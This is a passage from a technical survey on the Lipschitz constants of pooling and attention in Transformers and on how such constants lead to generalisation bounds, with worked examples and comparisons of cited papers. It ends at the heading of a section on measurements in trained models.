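The distances differ even more when the sets have different sizes. If we add a second copy of (5, 0) to X, the Hausdorff distance between the old and new sets is 0, and the maximum stays the same. The matching distance is 5, and the sum moves by 5. The earth mover's distance is about 0.92, because some of the mass on the other two vectors must move to (5, 0), and the mean moves by about 0.86.

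### The constants of the mean, the sum and the maximum

The table gives the constants for vectors with D coordinates. "Same size" marks constants that exist only if all sets have the same number n of vectors.

| Pooling | Earth mover's distance | Matching distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1/n (same size) | none |
| Sum | n (same size) | 1 | none |
| Maximum | n (same size) | 1 (same size) | √D |

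For the mean, the proof moves the mass of one set onto the other so that the average distance travelled is as small as possible. The difference between the two means is the sum of these movements, each weighted by the mass it carries, so its length is at most that average distance. The same argument with pairs instead of mass gives a constant of 1 for the sum.

For the maximum, suppose the Hausdorff distance between X and Y is h. The vector with the largest first coordinate in X has a vector of Y within h of it, so the largest first coordinate in Y is at most h lower. The same argument works with X and Y swapped and for every other coordinate, so the two maxima differ by at most h in each of their D coordinates, and their Euclidean distance is at most √D · h. The sets {(0, 0)} and {(1, 0), (0, 1)} attain this bound, since their Hausdorff distance is 1 and their maxima, (0, 0) and (1, 1),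 are √2 apart.

A pooling function can't have a Lipschitz constant if two sets at distance zero have different pooled outputs, and this rules out most of the other combinations. Levin and colleagues also consider a space in which padding an input with zeros doesn't change it. The matching distance between the original and padded inputs is then zero, but padding changes the mean of {1} from 1 to ½ and the maximum of {−1} from −1 to 0. Repeating every element equally often gives a set at earth mover's distance zero from the original but multiplies the sum, as in the earlier example of {0, 1} and {0, 0, 1, 1}. The Hausdorff distance stays zero even if we repeat only some of the vectors. The sets {0, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 1} are at Hausdorff distance zero although their means and sums differ, so mean and sum have no Lipschitz constant in this distance even when the sets have the same size.

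The maximum fails for the earth mover's distance in a different way. If one of n vectors moves by 1, the maximum can change by 1 while the distance is 1/n, so no Lipschitz constant works for every n. Nikolentzos and Skianis state this result for sets of limited size, but their counterexample uses sets whose size must grow with the proposed constant. If no set has more than n vectors, the vector that attains the maximum holds at least 1/n of the mass, so the maximum has a Lipschitz constant of at most √D · n.

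When all sets have n vectors, some optimal plan moves each vector's mass as a whole, so the matching distance, which sums the n movements, is exactly n times the earth mover's distance, which averages them. The mean's constant of 1/n for the matching distance in the table is therefore equivalent to a constant of 1 for the earth mover's distance, and doesn't imply greater stability.

In Alokhina and Li's Transformer, the mean over tokens followed by the pooling function therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_pool with respect to the earth mover's distance between sets of final hidden states, whatever the sizes of the sets. If the model used a sum instead of the mean, a finite L_pool would not be enough to guarantee a finite constant for the two steps together.

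Bias terms in the layers before pooling can also break the bound. Nikolentzos and Skianis show that, with biases, a network that applies the same layers to each vector and then sums the results may have no Lipschitz constant, even for the matching distance. If the first layer maps x to x + 1, adding the number 0.001 to a set changes the set by 0.001 in matching distance but increases the sum by 1.001. The problem disappears if there are no biases or if all sets have the same size.

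### One extreme token, or noise on every token

When a vector v joins n others, the new mean is (n · old mean + v) / (n + 1), so the mean moves by

‖v − old mean‖ / (n + 1).

Adding a vector v at distance 100 from the mean of 999 token vectors moves the mean by only 0.1. The earth mover's distance between the old and new sets is the average distance from v to the n old vectors, divided by n + 1. The Hausdorff distance between them is the distance from v to the nearest old vector, with no division by n + 1. A single extreme vector can determine every coordinate of the maximum.

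Nikolentzos and Skianis tested this on ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 three-dimensional computer models in 40 categories. They represented each model as a set of points and, after training, added one point to every test object, the longest vector found in any object. They also tested Polarity, which contains 10,662 snippets of film reviews, by adding random noise between 0 and 0.2 to every coordinate of every word vector.

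| Change to the test inputs | Accuracy lost with mean pooling | Accuracy lost with maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme point (ModelNet40) | 2.0 points (± 1.3) | 20.1 points (± 1.8) |
| Noise on every word vector (Polarity) | 13.6 points (± 7.1) | 4.8 points (± 3.7) |

The ModelNet40 result is what the formulas suggest, and the gap is far larger than the spread. The Polarity result is weaker evidence because the spreads overlap and the theory doesn't predict which method will do better. Both the earth mover's distance and the Hausdorff distance can reach 0.2 · √D under this noise, and the mean has the smaller constant.

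The noise on Polarity also has an average of 0.1, so it shifts the mean of every snippet by about 0.1 in each coordinate, however many words the snippet has. Noise centred on zero would largely cancel in the mean of a long text. The 13.6 points therefore reflect a common shift more than independent errors.

Another experiment compared the proven constants with results on real data. It used the vectors just before the pooling step for 100 ModelNet40 test objects, which gives 4,950 pairs. No pair exceeded its bound. The bounds were tight for the mean and the sum but rather loose for the maximum.

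### Attention pooling

Attention pooling replaces the plain mean with a weighted mean. In the version that Nikolentzos and Skianis analyse, a vector v receives the logit q · g(Wv), where q is a learned vector, W is a learned matrix and g is an activation function. If q is zero, all weights are equal and the result is the plain mean. The plain mean is not Lipschitz for the matching or Hausdorff distance, so attention pooling is not Lipschitz for them in general.

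It can fail for the earth mover's distance as well. In one dimension, let the logit be ReLU(−v), which is zero for positive numbers. The set {1000, 0.1} then has two equal weights and an output of about 500. If 0.1 becomes −0.1, its logit rises from 0 to 0.1 and its weight from 0.5 to about 0.525. The output falls by about 25, although the earth mover's distance between the two sets is 0.1 and the other two distances are 0.2. If we replace 1000 with 10000, the output falls by about 250. The weights change only slightly, but the change multiplies a very large vector. Fixing the set size doesn't prevent this, since both sets have two elements.

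The example only works if a vector can be arbitrarily far away. Suppose no vector is longer than R and the logit function has Lipschitz constant ℓ. Moving a vector by t then changes the output by t directly, plus at most 2R · ℓt through its logit, both multiplied by its attention weight. That weight is at most e^(2Rℓ) times the vector's share of the mass, because no two logits differ by more than 2Rℓ. Attention pooling therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most (1 + 2Rℓ) · e^(2Rℓ) for the earth mover's distance, for sets of any size. Normalising the vectors before pooling guarantees such an R.

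Using distances as logits doesn't help without this limit. In L2 attention every token is at distance zero from its own key, but a pooling query is a fixed vector that no token has to be near. Nikolentzos and Skianis give a counterexample in which ReLU maps a very distant vector and a nearby one to the same point, so both receive the same logit.

*Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes another design, which avoids the problem because the tokens supply only the queries, while the keys and values are learned parameters. Each token's result is then an average of fixed vectors, and the softmax constant of ½ gives a Lipschitz constant of at most half the product of the spectral norms of the key and value matrices, however long the tokens are. Averaging these results over all tokens into one vector doesn't raise the constant when inputs are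 compared by the earth mover's distance.

### Pooling by reading a single token

Many Transformers output the vector of one designated token, such as the last token or a learned "class token" added to the input. This output has no Lipschitz constant for any of the three set distances, because reordering the tokens leaves the set unchanged but can change which vector is in the designated position. For sequences of fixed length the constant is 1, since the output moves exactly as far as that token's vector does.

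This constant of 1 leaves out most of the pooling, which happens inside attention. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) notes that, apart from the last feed-forward layer, a class token and a form of learned attention pooling differ only in the query vector. So with a class token, the last attention layer takes the weighted average, and a bound on that layer has to account for the average's sensitivity.

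*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) compares pooling methods for one Transformer block and inputs of fixed length n. Its bounds share an expression for the block and differ only in a factor for the pooling method, which is 1/√n for the mean, 1 for a single token, √n for the sum and √min(n, D) for the maximum. The mean had a factor of 1 when we measured the largest movement of any token, but here the distance is the spectral norm of the change in the whole matrix of tokens. If all tokens move by ε in the same direction, that norm is √n · ε while the mean moves by ε, which gives the factor of 1/√n. The shared expression contains a term proportional to n, so the full bound for mean pooling still grows like √n.

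Ennadir and colleagues treat a larger factor as a sign that a method preserves local detail. But the factors come from upper bounds on sensitivity, and a high upper bound doesn't prove that a method separates similar inputs. Their results on next-word prediction with GPT-2 also fit the idea poorly. The right word was among the top ten predictions 84.6 per cent of the time with the last token, 38.8 per cent with the mean and only 29.4 per cent with the sum, which has the largest factor. A likelier explanation is that GPT-2 had already been trained to predict the next word from the last token. When the task was to classify banking queries, the mean did better than the last token, scoring 86.5 per cent against 45.5.

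Their attention pooling uses learned fixed vectors, like the Lipschitz design above. It was by far the best method for filling gaps in several time series. On the banking queries, it reached 87.0 per cent with GPT-2 but only 51.1 per cent with the larger Llama3-8B, where the standard deviation was 34 points. A finite Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that training will find good weights.

The gap between the last token and the mean can also be small after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared them on Llama-3.2-3B using F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The last token scored 0.853 and the mean 0.864 on one dataset, and they scored 0.866 and 0.851 on another. A learned token at the start of the input scored 0.301 and 0.000, probably because tokens in this model attend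 only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first one receives no information from the text. Its output would then be the same for every text, so it would have a Lipschitz constant of zero with respect to the text but could not be used to classify it.

### From a pooling constant to a bound under distribution shift

A constant for a whole network also limits how much worse it can do on inputs from a different source, for example longer documents. Nikolentzos and Skianis take the bound from Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*. It concerns models that output a number between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no question, and it measures error as the average absolute difference from the true answer. The source is the distribution of the training data and the target is the new one. If every model in the class has a Lipschitz constant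 of at most L, then

target error ≤ source error + 2L · W + λ.

W is the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance between the two input distributions. Each input is a set, so computing W requires a distance between sets. This is the earth mover's distance for mean pooling and the Hausdorff distance for maximum pooling. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the model in the class that minimises this sum.

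The proof by Shen and colleagues compares a model h with h* in three steps.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the average disagreement |h − h*| on the target.
2. Since h and h* each have a constant of at most L, their disagreement has a constant of at most 2L. The average of such a function differs between the two distributions by at most 2L · W.
3. The average disagreement on the source is at most the source error of h plus that of h*.

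Adding these up gives the bound. It is vacuous once 2L · W reaches 1, for instance with L = 5 and W = 0.1. The term λ is unknown without labels from the target, and *Addressing distributional shifts in operations management* (2023) warns that it can be large in practice. Lowering L doesn't always help, because a stricter limit excludes candidates for h* and can increase λ.

To test the connection, Nikolentzos and Skianis sorted 2,000 Polarity snippets by length and divided them into ten groups of 200. They trained models on the shortest or the longest group and measured accuracy on all ten. For models trained on the shortest group, the correlation between W and the drop in accuracy was 0.92 with mean pooling and 0.90 with maximum pooling. For models trained on the longest group, it was 0.94 and 0.90, respectively.

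These correlations support using W as a rough warning sign, but they don't test the factor 2L. If we multiply all distances by 100, a correlation stays the same, but the 2L · W term in the bound becomes 100 times larger. For their plots, Nikolentzos and Skianis also rescaled the distances so that the largest one equalled the largest loss of accuracy, which removes the scale needed to test the factor. Such a test would compare 2L · W + λ with the increase in error, measured as the theorem defines it. Accuracy doesn't measure that error, because it counts yes-or-no decisions, and a decision that jumps from 0 to 1 generally has no Lipschitz constant.

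The ten groups also differ systematically in length, so any quantity that grows with the difference in length, such as the gap in average word count, might correlate with the lost accuracy about as well as W does.

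## Proofs about more training examples: three routes from a constant to a generalisation bound

Three kinds of proof lead to bounds on the generalisation gap, each using a different constant. The first groups similar inputs together, which works if the model's loss changes slowly with the input. The second groups similar models together, which works if the model's output changes slowly with the weights. The third bounds how much the result of training changes when one training example is replaced.

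### Small cells of inputs

Xu and Mannor (2012), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of labelled examples into J cells before looking at the data. They call a training method robust if the trained model's loss on any example differs by at most ε from its loss on a training example in the same cell. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the input, and no two inputs in a cell are more than w apart, then ε is at most L · w. The proof below assumes losses between 0 and 1.

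1. The share of training examples in each cell is close to the cell's true probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the differences over all cells add up to at most √((2J ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m).
2. If the loss were constant within each cell, the gap could come only from these differences, so it would be no larger than their sum.
3. The loss actually varies by up to L · w within a cell, which adds at most L · w to the gap.

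The difficulty is the number of cells. Suppose inputs have D coordinates between 0 and 1, there are two possible labels, and L = 1 when we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. Cells of width 0.1 keep the contribution of step 3 to 0.1, but there are 2 · 10^D of them. Reducing the term in step 1 to 0.1 as well takes about 139 examples per cell, or about 28,000 in total for D = 2 and 2.8 trillion for D = 10. For a single token with 768 coordinates, the total has 771 digits.

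Halving the Lipschitz constant L allows cells twice as wide, which divides the number needed by up to 2^D. But a million examples support only about 7,200 cells, enough to cut 11 of the 768 coordinates in half. The cells still have width 1 in the other 757, so the bound is useful only if the loss barely changes across the whole input space.

Real data may occupy only a small part of that space. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi et al., 2022) replaces J, apart from a logarithm, with the number of cells that contain training examples. This makes the bound much tighter when examples cluster. If every example has its own cell, however, that number is m and the bound is vacuous again.

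Covering all functions with a given Lipschitz constant is hard for the same reason, because we have to specify roughly one value per cell. Treating logits, values and pooling separately helps. If tokens are points with three coordinates and each pair is encoded by its displacement, the logit function has nine input coordinates. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals gives a billion cells. A whole input of 1,000 such points has 3,000 coordinates, so the same division gives 10^3000 cells. A class with separate limits on the parts, like Alokhina and Li's, is therefore far smaller than the class of all Lipschitz functions of the whole input, although a billion cells is still a lot.

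### Covering the weights, and the role of the margin

A network with a fixed architecture is much more constrained than an arbitrary Lipschitz function, because a finite list of weights determines it. A proof can therefore cover the weight matrices instead, using the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights.

Many of these proofs use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. To compute it, one gives each training example a random sign, finds the function in the class whose outputs correlate best with the signs, and averages that correlation over all choices of signs. The result is 0 for a single fixed function and 1 for a class of functions with outputs ±1 that can reproduce every pattern of signs. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) uses a version in which the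 gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus a term that shrinks like 1/√m. If the logarithm of the covering number at distance ε is C/ε², the Rademacher complexity is at most about √(C/m), apart from a logarithmic factor. The bounds below differ mainly in their value of C.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, applied this approach to ordinary networks without attention. Their bound uses the margin, the class score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_K, activations of constant 1 and inputs of length up to B, the expected error rate is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a term of order

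B · ∏ ‖W_k‖ · [Σ (‖W_k‖₂,₁ / ‖W_k‖)^(2/3)]^(3/2) / (γ√m).

Here ‖W‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of W's columns, and the formula leaves out logarithms and a smaller confidence term. The product of spectral norms appears in a proof about weights because the earlier layers determine how large a signal reaches layer k, and the later layers determine how much an error made there can grow.

Dividing by γ is essential. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger without changing any of the classifier's decisions. It also makes every margin ten times larger, so the ratio stays the same. We can therefore infer little about how a classifier generalises from its Lipschitz constant unless we also know its margins.

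### Attention, sequence length and the choice of norm

Suppose no token vector has norm greater than 1, and we replace an attention layer's logit matrix A by a matrix within spectral distance a and its value matrix V by one within spectral distance b. Replacing A moves each logit by at most a, so the attention weights change by at most a in total and the output by at most ‖V‖ · a. Replacing V changes the output by at most b, with no factor of ‖V‖. The layer's total error is therefore at most b + ‖V‖ · a.

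Each later layer can multiply this error by its Lipschitz constant with respect to its input, which is ‖V‖ · (1 + 2‖A‖) when we measure the largest movement of any token. If both norms are 1, that constant is 3, and an error in the first of 12 layers can grow by a factor of 3¹¹, or about 177,000. Bounding the logits therefore matters mainly because it limits how much errors grow from layer to layer.

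*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel, Kakade and Zhang, 2022) uses such an argument to prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens n. The logarithm arises because a matrix in the cover must be accurate on all m · n token vectors from the m training examples, and the size of the cover depends on the logarithm of m · n.

Trauger and Tewari removed the dependence on n. One of their arguments assumes that the absolute values of each token's coordinates sum to at most B. Every such token is a weighted average of vectors that have a single non-zero coordinate, equal to B or −B. Two matrices that nearly agree on those vectors therefore nearly agree on every token. Checking D vectors is enough, where D is the number of coordinates, however many tokens there are.

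A second argument allows tokens of Euclidean length up to 1 but limits the sum of the absolute entries of the matrix to some B. Such a matrix is a weighted average of matrices with a single non-zero entry of size B. By a result called Maurey's lemma, an average of only B²/ε² of these simple matrices comes within ε of it. Since a D × D matrix has D² possible positions and two signs, the logarithm of the covering number is at most

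(B² / ε²) · ln(2D² + 1).

For a 100 × 100 matrix with B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm of the norm-based cover's size is about 990, compared with about 30,000 for a standard cover of all 10,000 entries. For the 100 × 100 identity matrix, whose entries sum to 100, the norm-based figure rises to 9.9 million, while the standard one is about 53,000. Norm-based bounds therefore improve on counting parameters only when the matrices are small in the norm that the bound uses.

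Trauger and Tewari's theorem for a single layer shows the same sensitivity. The norms of the value matrix, the output matrix and the final readout vector multiply the bound, and only the logit matrix needs a cover. With D = 768, a million examples and all norms equal to 1, their formula gives about 0.05, up to an unspecified constant factor. If the logit matrix is the identity instead, its entries sum to 768 and the leading factor alone is 5.7.

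Removing the logarithm of n can also make the bound larger overall, because it replaces the sum of column lengths with the sum of absolute entries. The second norm can be larger by a factor of √D, about 28 for D = 768, as it is for a dense orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value. By comparison, going from a thousand to a million tokens doubles ln n, which makes a bound proportional to √(ln n) only about 1.4 times larger. For a diagonal matrix the two norms are equal, so removing the logarithm has no such drawback. In either case, removing it only stops the bound from getting worse as inputs grow longer and doesn't make it improve with n.

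For Transformers with several layers, both papers use a simplified normalisation step that shortens any token vector longer than 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. This step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A bound for a standard Transformer would have to account for the much larger constants of RMSNorm or LayerNorm in every layer, and for the residual connections that the simplified layers omit.

### Three bounds from 2026

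Errors grow from layer to layer, which makes norm-based bounds exponential in depth. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, reduce this dependence by using all the singular values of each matrix. They split the singular values at a threshold and cover the two parts of the matrix separately. The part above the threshold has low rank, so few numbers describe it. The part below has small entries, so a coarse norm-based cover is enough. For example, a 768 × 768 matrix with singular values 1, ½, ¼ and so on has full rank, but the part above a threshold of 0.01 has rank seven.

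The bound measures each matrix by summing the pth powers of its singular values, where p is between 0 and 2. This sum is the rank at p = 0 and the sum of squared entries at p = 2. If an error can grow by a factor of C per layer, K layers contribute C^(Kp/(p+2)). With C = 3 and K = 12, that is 729 at p = 2, 81 at p = 1 and 1 at p = 0. Lowering p to 0 removes the exponential growth, but each nonzero singular value then adds 1 to the sum, however small it is.

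The index can be different for every matrix, and we can choose it after training, because the proof covers a fine grid of possible indices and a series of growing size limits in advance. This adds a term of about √(K ln(K + ln D) / m), or 0.006 for 12 layers, 768 coordinates and a million examples. The limits on the spectral norms still have to be fixed beforehand.

Sakai and Imaizumi compare their result with the two earlier bounds for the case where only the matrices' spectral norms are known. The table gives the leading factors for K = 12, D = 768 and C = 3, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of examples m at which the factor divided by √m falls to 1.

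| Bound | Leading factor | Value | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and Imaizumi, p = 0 | √K · D | 2,660 | 7.1 million |
| Edelman and colleagues | C^K · K^(3/2) · D | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Trauger and Tewari | C^K · K^(3/2) · D^(3/2) | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10²³ |

The improvement is very large, but the bound in the first row is essentially a parameter count. The three matrices in each layer have 3KD² entries in total, and the bound is proportional to the square root of that number divided by m. It can do better than a parameter count only if the singular values of the trained matrices shrink quickly.

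To see whether they do, Sakai and Imaizumi computed adapted versions of the leading factors for a family of small published BERT models. Their factor grew more slowly with depth and width than the one from Edelman and colleagues. They scaled both curves to start at 1 for the smallest model, so the comparison shows only relative growth, not whether either bound is below 1. They also don't treat the numbers as values of the theorem's bound, since BERT has several heads and other parts that the theorem leaves out.

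Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for a faster rate in m. They bound the excess risk, the expected loss of the trained model minus that of the best model available. Their tool is a variant of the Rademacher complexity that subtracts a multiple of each function's average square, so that functions far from the best one count for less. With bounded inputs and weights and a Lipschitz loss, the excess risk for several layers is at most of order

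(1 + ln N(ε)) / m + ε,

plus the approximation error of the class, where N(ε) is the covering number at distance ε.

If every matrix has limited rank, ln N(ε) grows only with ln(1/ε), and choosing ε = 1/m gives a rate close to 1/m. The product of the layer constants also appears inside a logarithm. Each layer contributes a factor of 1 + 4‖A‖ times the other norms. With all norms equal to 1, the product over twelve layers is 5¹², or about 244 million, but its natural logarithm is about 19.

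The norm-based version of the theorem is doubtful. The logarithm of its covering number is proportional to 1/ε², so the formula above gives a term of order 1/(mε²). The theorem instead has ln(1/ε²)/m, which is what taking the logarithm twice would give. With the larger term, the best choice of ε gives a rate of m^(−1/3), which is slower than the usual 1/√m. The rank-based result doesn't have this problem, but its rate of P/m, where P is the effective number of parameters, is smaller than √(P/m) only when m exceeds P.

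Kong and colleagues prove a bound for next-token prediction that also depends on the number of parameters. They cap every entry of the weight matrices, and the bound depends only on the logarithm of this cap. The error from having finitely many documents is proportional to a sum of terms for the embedding, attention and feed-forward parts, divided by the number of documents. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates, the embedding term alone is 38 million, so more than 38 million documents are needed to bring its contribution below 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

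Their theorem also assumes that text follows a statistical model in which a universal function of the last few tokens and a function specific to the document jointly determine the next token. Both functions must be smooth and bounded. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement doesn't fit the near-zero probabilities of most tokens in real text. None of the three papers computes its bound for a trained Transformer.

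### Replacing one training example

Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded the generalisation gap in 2002 without covering a function class. If replacing one training example and retraining changes the loss on any example by at most β on average, the expected gap is at most β.

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) derives such a β for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one random example at a time. It compares two training runs that make the same random choices on datasets that differ in one example. At each step, the chance of drawing that example is 1/m. When it is drawn, the two runs' weights move apart by at most 2ηα, where η is the step size and α is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, the other updates don't push the runs further apart, so after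 T steps the expected difference in loss is at most 2α²ηT/m.

With α = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 steps on 10,000 examples, this gives 0.02, but with α = 10 it gives 2, which is vacuous. A Transformer's loss isn't convex, so the other updates can amplify the difference, and the bound for non-convex losses is weaker.

Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, connect α to the attention logits. Let s be the largest difference between any two logits of the same token. They bound the softmax constant by e^s/n and carry this bound through each layer to get a bound on α that is again exponential in depth. The softmax bound is loose when the logits are spread out. For n = 1,000 and s = 10, e^s/n is about 22, although Nair's result caps the constant at ½, measured in the same distance.

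They use the bound to compare forms of attention. If each token attends only to the few tokens with the highest logits, s can be much smaller. Restricting attention to a fixed window doesn't generally reduce s, because the window may contain both very high and very low logits. This compares upper bounds, so it suggests an explanation for differences in training but can't establish one.

### Replacing one example inside a prompt

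During in-context learning, a Transformer receives a few solved examples in its input and predicts the answer to a new question without changing its weights. The examples work like a small training set. Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, asked how much the prediction can change if one example changes. This measures the network's sensitivity to its input, restricted to changes in a single example.

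Their theorem assumes inputs and labels of length at most 1, value matrices and feed-forward layers with spectral norm at most 1, and logit matrices with spectral norm at most Γ/2. For a prompt of q tokens and K layers, replacing one example moves the output by at most

(2/q) · [(1 + Γ) · e^Γ]^K.

The condition on Γ limits how much attention one token can receive. All logits lie between −Γ/2 and Γ/2, so no attention weight exceeds e^Γ/q. If Γ grows like ln q, a single example can keep a fixed share of the attention however long the prompt is, and Li and colleagues show that stability can then fail. Stability can also fail if the replaced token is the last one, whose vector the model reads out.

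With Γ = 1 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 0.01 for one layer and about 1.3 million for 12 layers. Reducing Γ to 0.1 lowers the 12-layer bound to 0.02, but the attention is then nearly uniform. Castin and colleagues' estimates for BERT and GPT-2 suggest that the quantity corresponding to Γ/2 is in the hundreds, whereas ln q is only about 7 for 1,000 tokens. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for such models.

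A network can be stable even when this bound is huge. Li and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 architecture on synthetic regression tasks, then replaced one example in the prompt with another whose label had its sign reversed. The effect on the error shrank as the prompt grew, which is consistent with the factor 1/q.

Stability also matters for how much the model learns from its training prompts. Suppose it trains on T tasks, with one prompt of r examples for each. The tasks are independent, but each prediction within a prompt depends on all the examples before it. Li and colleagues reveal the examples one at a time and use stability to limit how much each can change the expected average loss. Together with a cover of the class, this gives an excess risk proportional to

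(1 + S · ln r) / √(rT),

where S is the stability constant, equal to 2 · [(1 + Γ) · e^Γ]^K for a loss with Lipschitz constant 1. Treating each prompt as a single observation gives 1/√T. For r = 1,000, the new bound is better only if S is below about 4.4, apart from constants, and with 12 layers this requires Γ to be below about 0.03.

The cover also makes the bound depend on the size of the model, which doesn't match Li and colleagues' experiments. In linear regression with d coefficients, the error on unseen tasks depended on the number of training tasks relative to d², and it hardly changed when they varied the number of parameters by a factor of up to 64.

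### When a larger logit scale predicts better

The bounds so far get tighter as the logits' Lipschitz constant shrinks, but they limit only the generalisation gap or the sensitivity. A model whose logits are the same for every input is very stable but may still predict badly.

Suppose a target function is a straight line with slope L, and a model must predict its value at 0 from two noisy examples, one at 0 and one at 1. The noise has variance σ². If the prediction is an average that gives the distant example a weight of a, the expected squared error is

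a²L² + σ² · [a² + (1 − a)²].

The first term is the bias from using a distant example, and the second is the remaining noise. The best average gives the near example 1 + L²/σ² times the weight of the distant one, so their logits must differ by ln(1 + L²/σ²). With σ = 1, this difference is 0 for a flat line, 0.7 for a slope of 1 and 2.3 for a slope of 3. Since the examples are 1 apart, a logit function with a Lipschitz constant below 2.3 cannot make the best prediction for the line with slope 3.

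Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, proved a general version for one softmax attention layer. The inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the prompt has r examples. Each logit is the dot product of an example and the query, multiplied by a learned scale. A larger scale concentrates attention on the examples nearest the query. The result covers targets made of two linear pieces with slopes of at most L, and noise with variance σ² within a certain range. The scale that minimises the training loss then lies between Λ^(1/(d+2)) and Λ^(2/(d+2)), up to constants, where Λ = rL²/σ². This scale therefore increases with the slope of the target and the number of examples, and decreases with noise.

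For d = 5, L = 1, σ = 0.01 and 20 examples, the two limits are 5.7 and 33, ignoring constant factors. This range is wide, but both limits move in the same direction. In experiments, the learned scale also rose with L and r, and grew more slowly when there was more noise.

Using the wrong scale increases error. If the new targets are steeper than those in training, the model averages over examples that are too far away, and if they are flatter, it averages over too few and keeps unnecessary noise. Collins and colleagues tested this on cosine functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and found that matching the smoothness mattered more than matching the kind of function. A layer trained on linear functions with the same constant did well, while layers trained on cosines with constants of 0.1 and 10 did much worse.

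This result is in tension with the condition for prompt stability, because the best scale grows like a power of r and in long prompts eventually exceeds ln q, the point at which the stability theorem stops being informative. The best predictor can still be stable on typical prompts, because its window narrows slowly enough to contain more and more examples. The theorem must also cover prompts in which only one example is near the query and determines the answer. Collins and colleagues studied only one attention layer. In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers change during training, so the best scale there may follow a different rule.

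### Can uniform bounds explain deep learning?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that covering-number bounds have a problem beyond loose constants. These bounds are uniform, meaning they limit the generalisation gap for every model in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter construct learning problems where any such bound is nearly vacuous, even if the class contains only models that training is likely to produce.

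A simplified version of their linear example shows how. Each input has one useful coordinate, equal to the label (1 or −1) times 0.07, and a random noise vector of length 1 in a million dimensions. The linear classifier's weight vector is the sum of 100 training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

- On a new example, the useful coordinate contributes about 0.5 in favour of the correct label. The noise contributes only about 0.01 in either direction, because the new noise vector is almost at right angles to the old ones. The classifier is nearly always right.
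- On a training example, the classifier has also memorised the noise vector, which contributes 1. The total is about 1.5, and the classifier is right.
- On a mirrored training example, with the noise vector reversed, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The classifier gets every mirrored example wrong.

The mirrored dataset is exactly as likely as the original one. A uniform bound has to hold for this classifier on the mirrored dataset too, where its error rate is 100 per cent although its expected error is almost zero. So the bound must allow a difference of almost 1, even though the real gap after training is close to zero. Choosing better norms or a finer cover can't change this.

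Nagarajan and Kolter also found that the norms in existing bounds can grow with the number of training examples, so the bounds get larger while the test error falls. Their constructions, which use linear classifiers and simple networks, prove that uniform bounds can fail, but not that such bounds must fail for Transformers trained on text.

One reply is that the gap on the mirrored dataset is harmless, because the expected loss is far below the loss on the data. Covering numbers and Rademacher complexity usually bound the gap in both directions together, so the resulting bounds must still allow for it. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) restricts the uniform bound to predictors with zero error on the training data. In a linear regression problem where the ordinary uniform bound over a norm ball fails, the restricted bound explains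 why the predictor generalises. The restriction also excludes the mirrored example, because the classifier has a high error on that dataset.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) applies the uniform bound to a simpler substitute for the trained model and separately bounds the difference between the two. In the example, the substitute could keep the useful coordinate and drop the memorised noise. This substitute makes nearly the same predictions on new data and belongs to a very small class. For a Transformer, the hard part is finding a substitute that leaves out what the model has memorised and still predicts as well.

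Stability avoids the objection in this example. If we replace one training example, the classifier no longer contains that example's noise vector, and the total for that example falls from 1.5 to about 0.5, so the decision stays correct. Compression can also avoid the objection. Lotfi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2-sized models in a restricted form that takes few bits to describe, and obtained non-vacuous bounds. Those bounds depend on the number of bits in the description and don't use a Lipschitz constant.

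## Measurements on trained models: how large the constants are and whether they track generalisation

The proofs bound a layer's sensitivity for every input they allow. Measurements on trained models show how close layers come to those bounds on real text and images, and whether networks with smaller Lipschitz constants also have smaller generalisation gaps.

### Measuring the constant at one input

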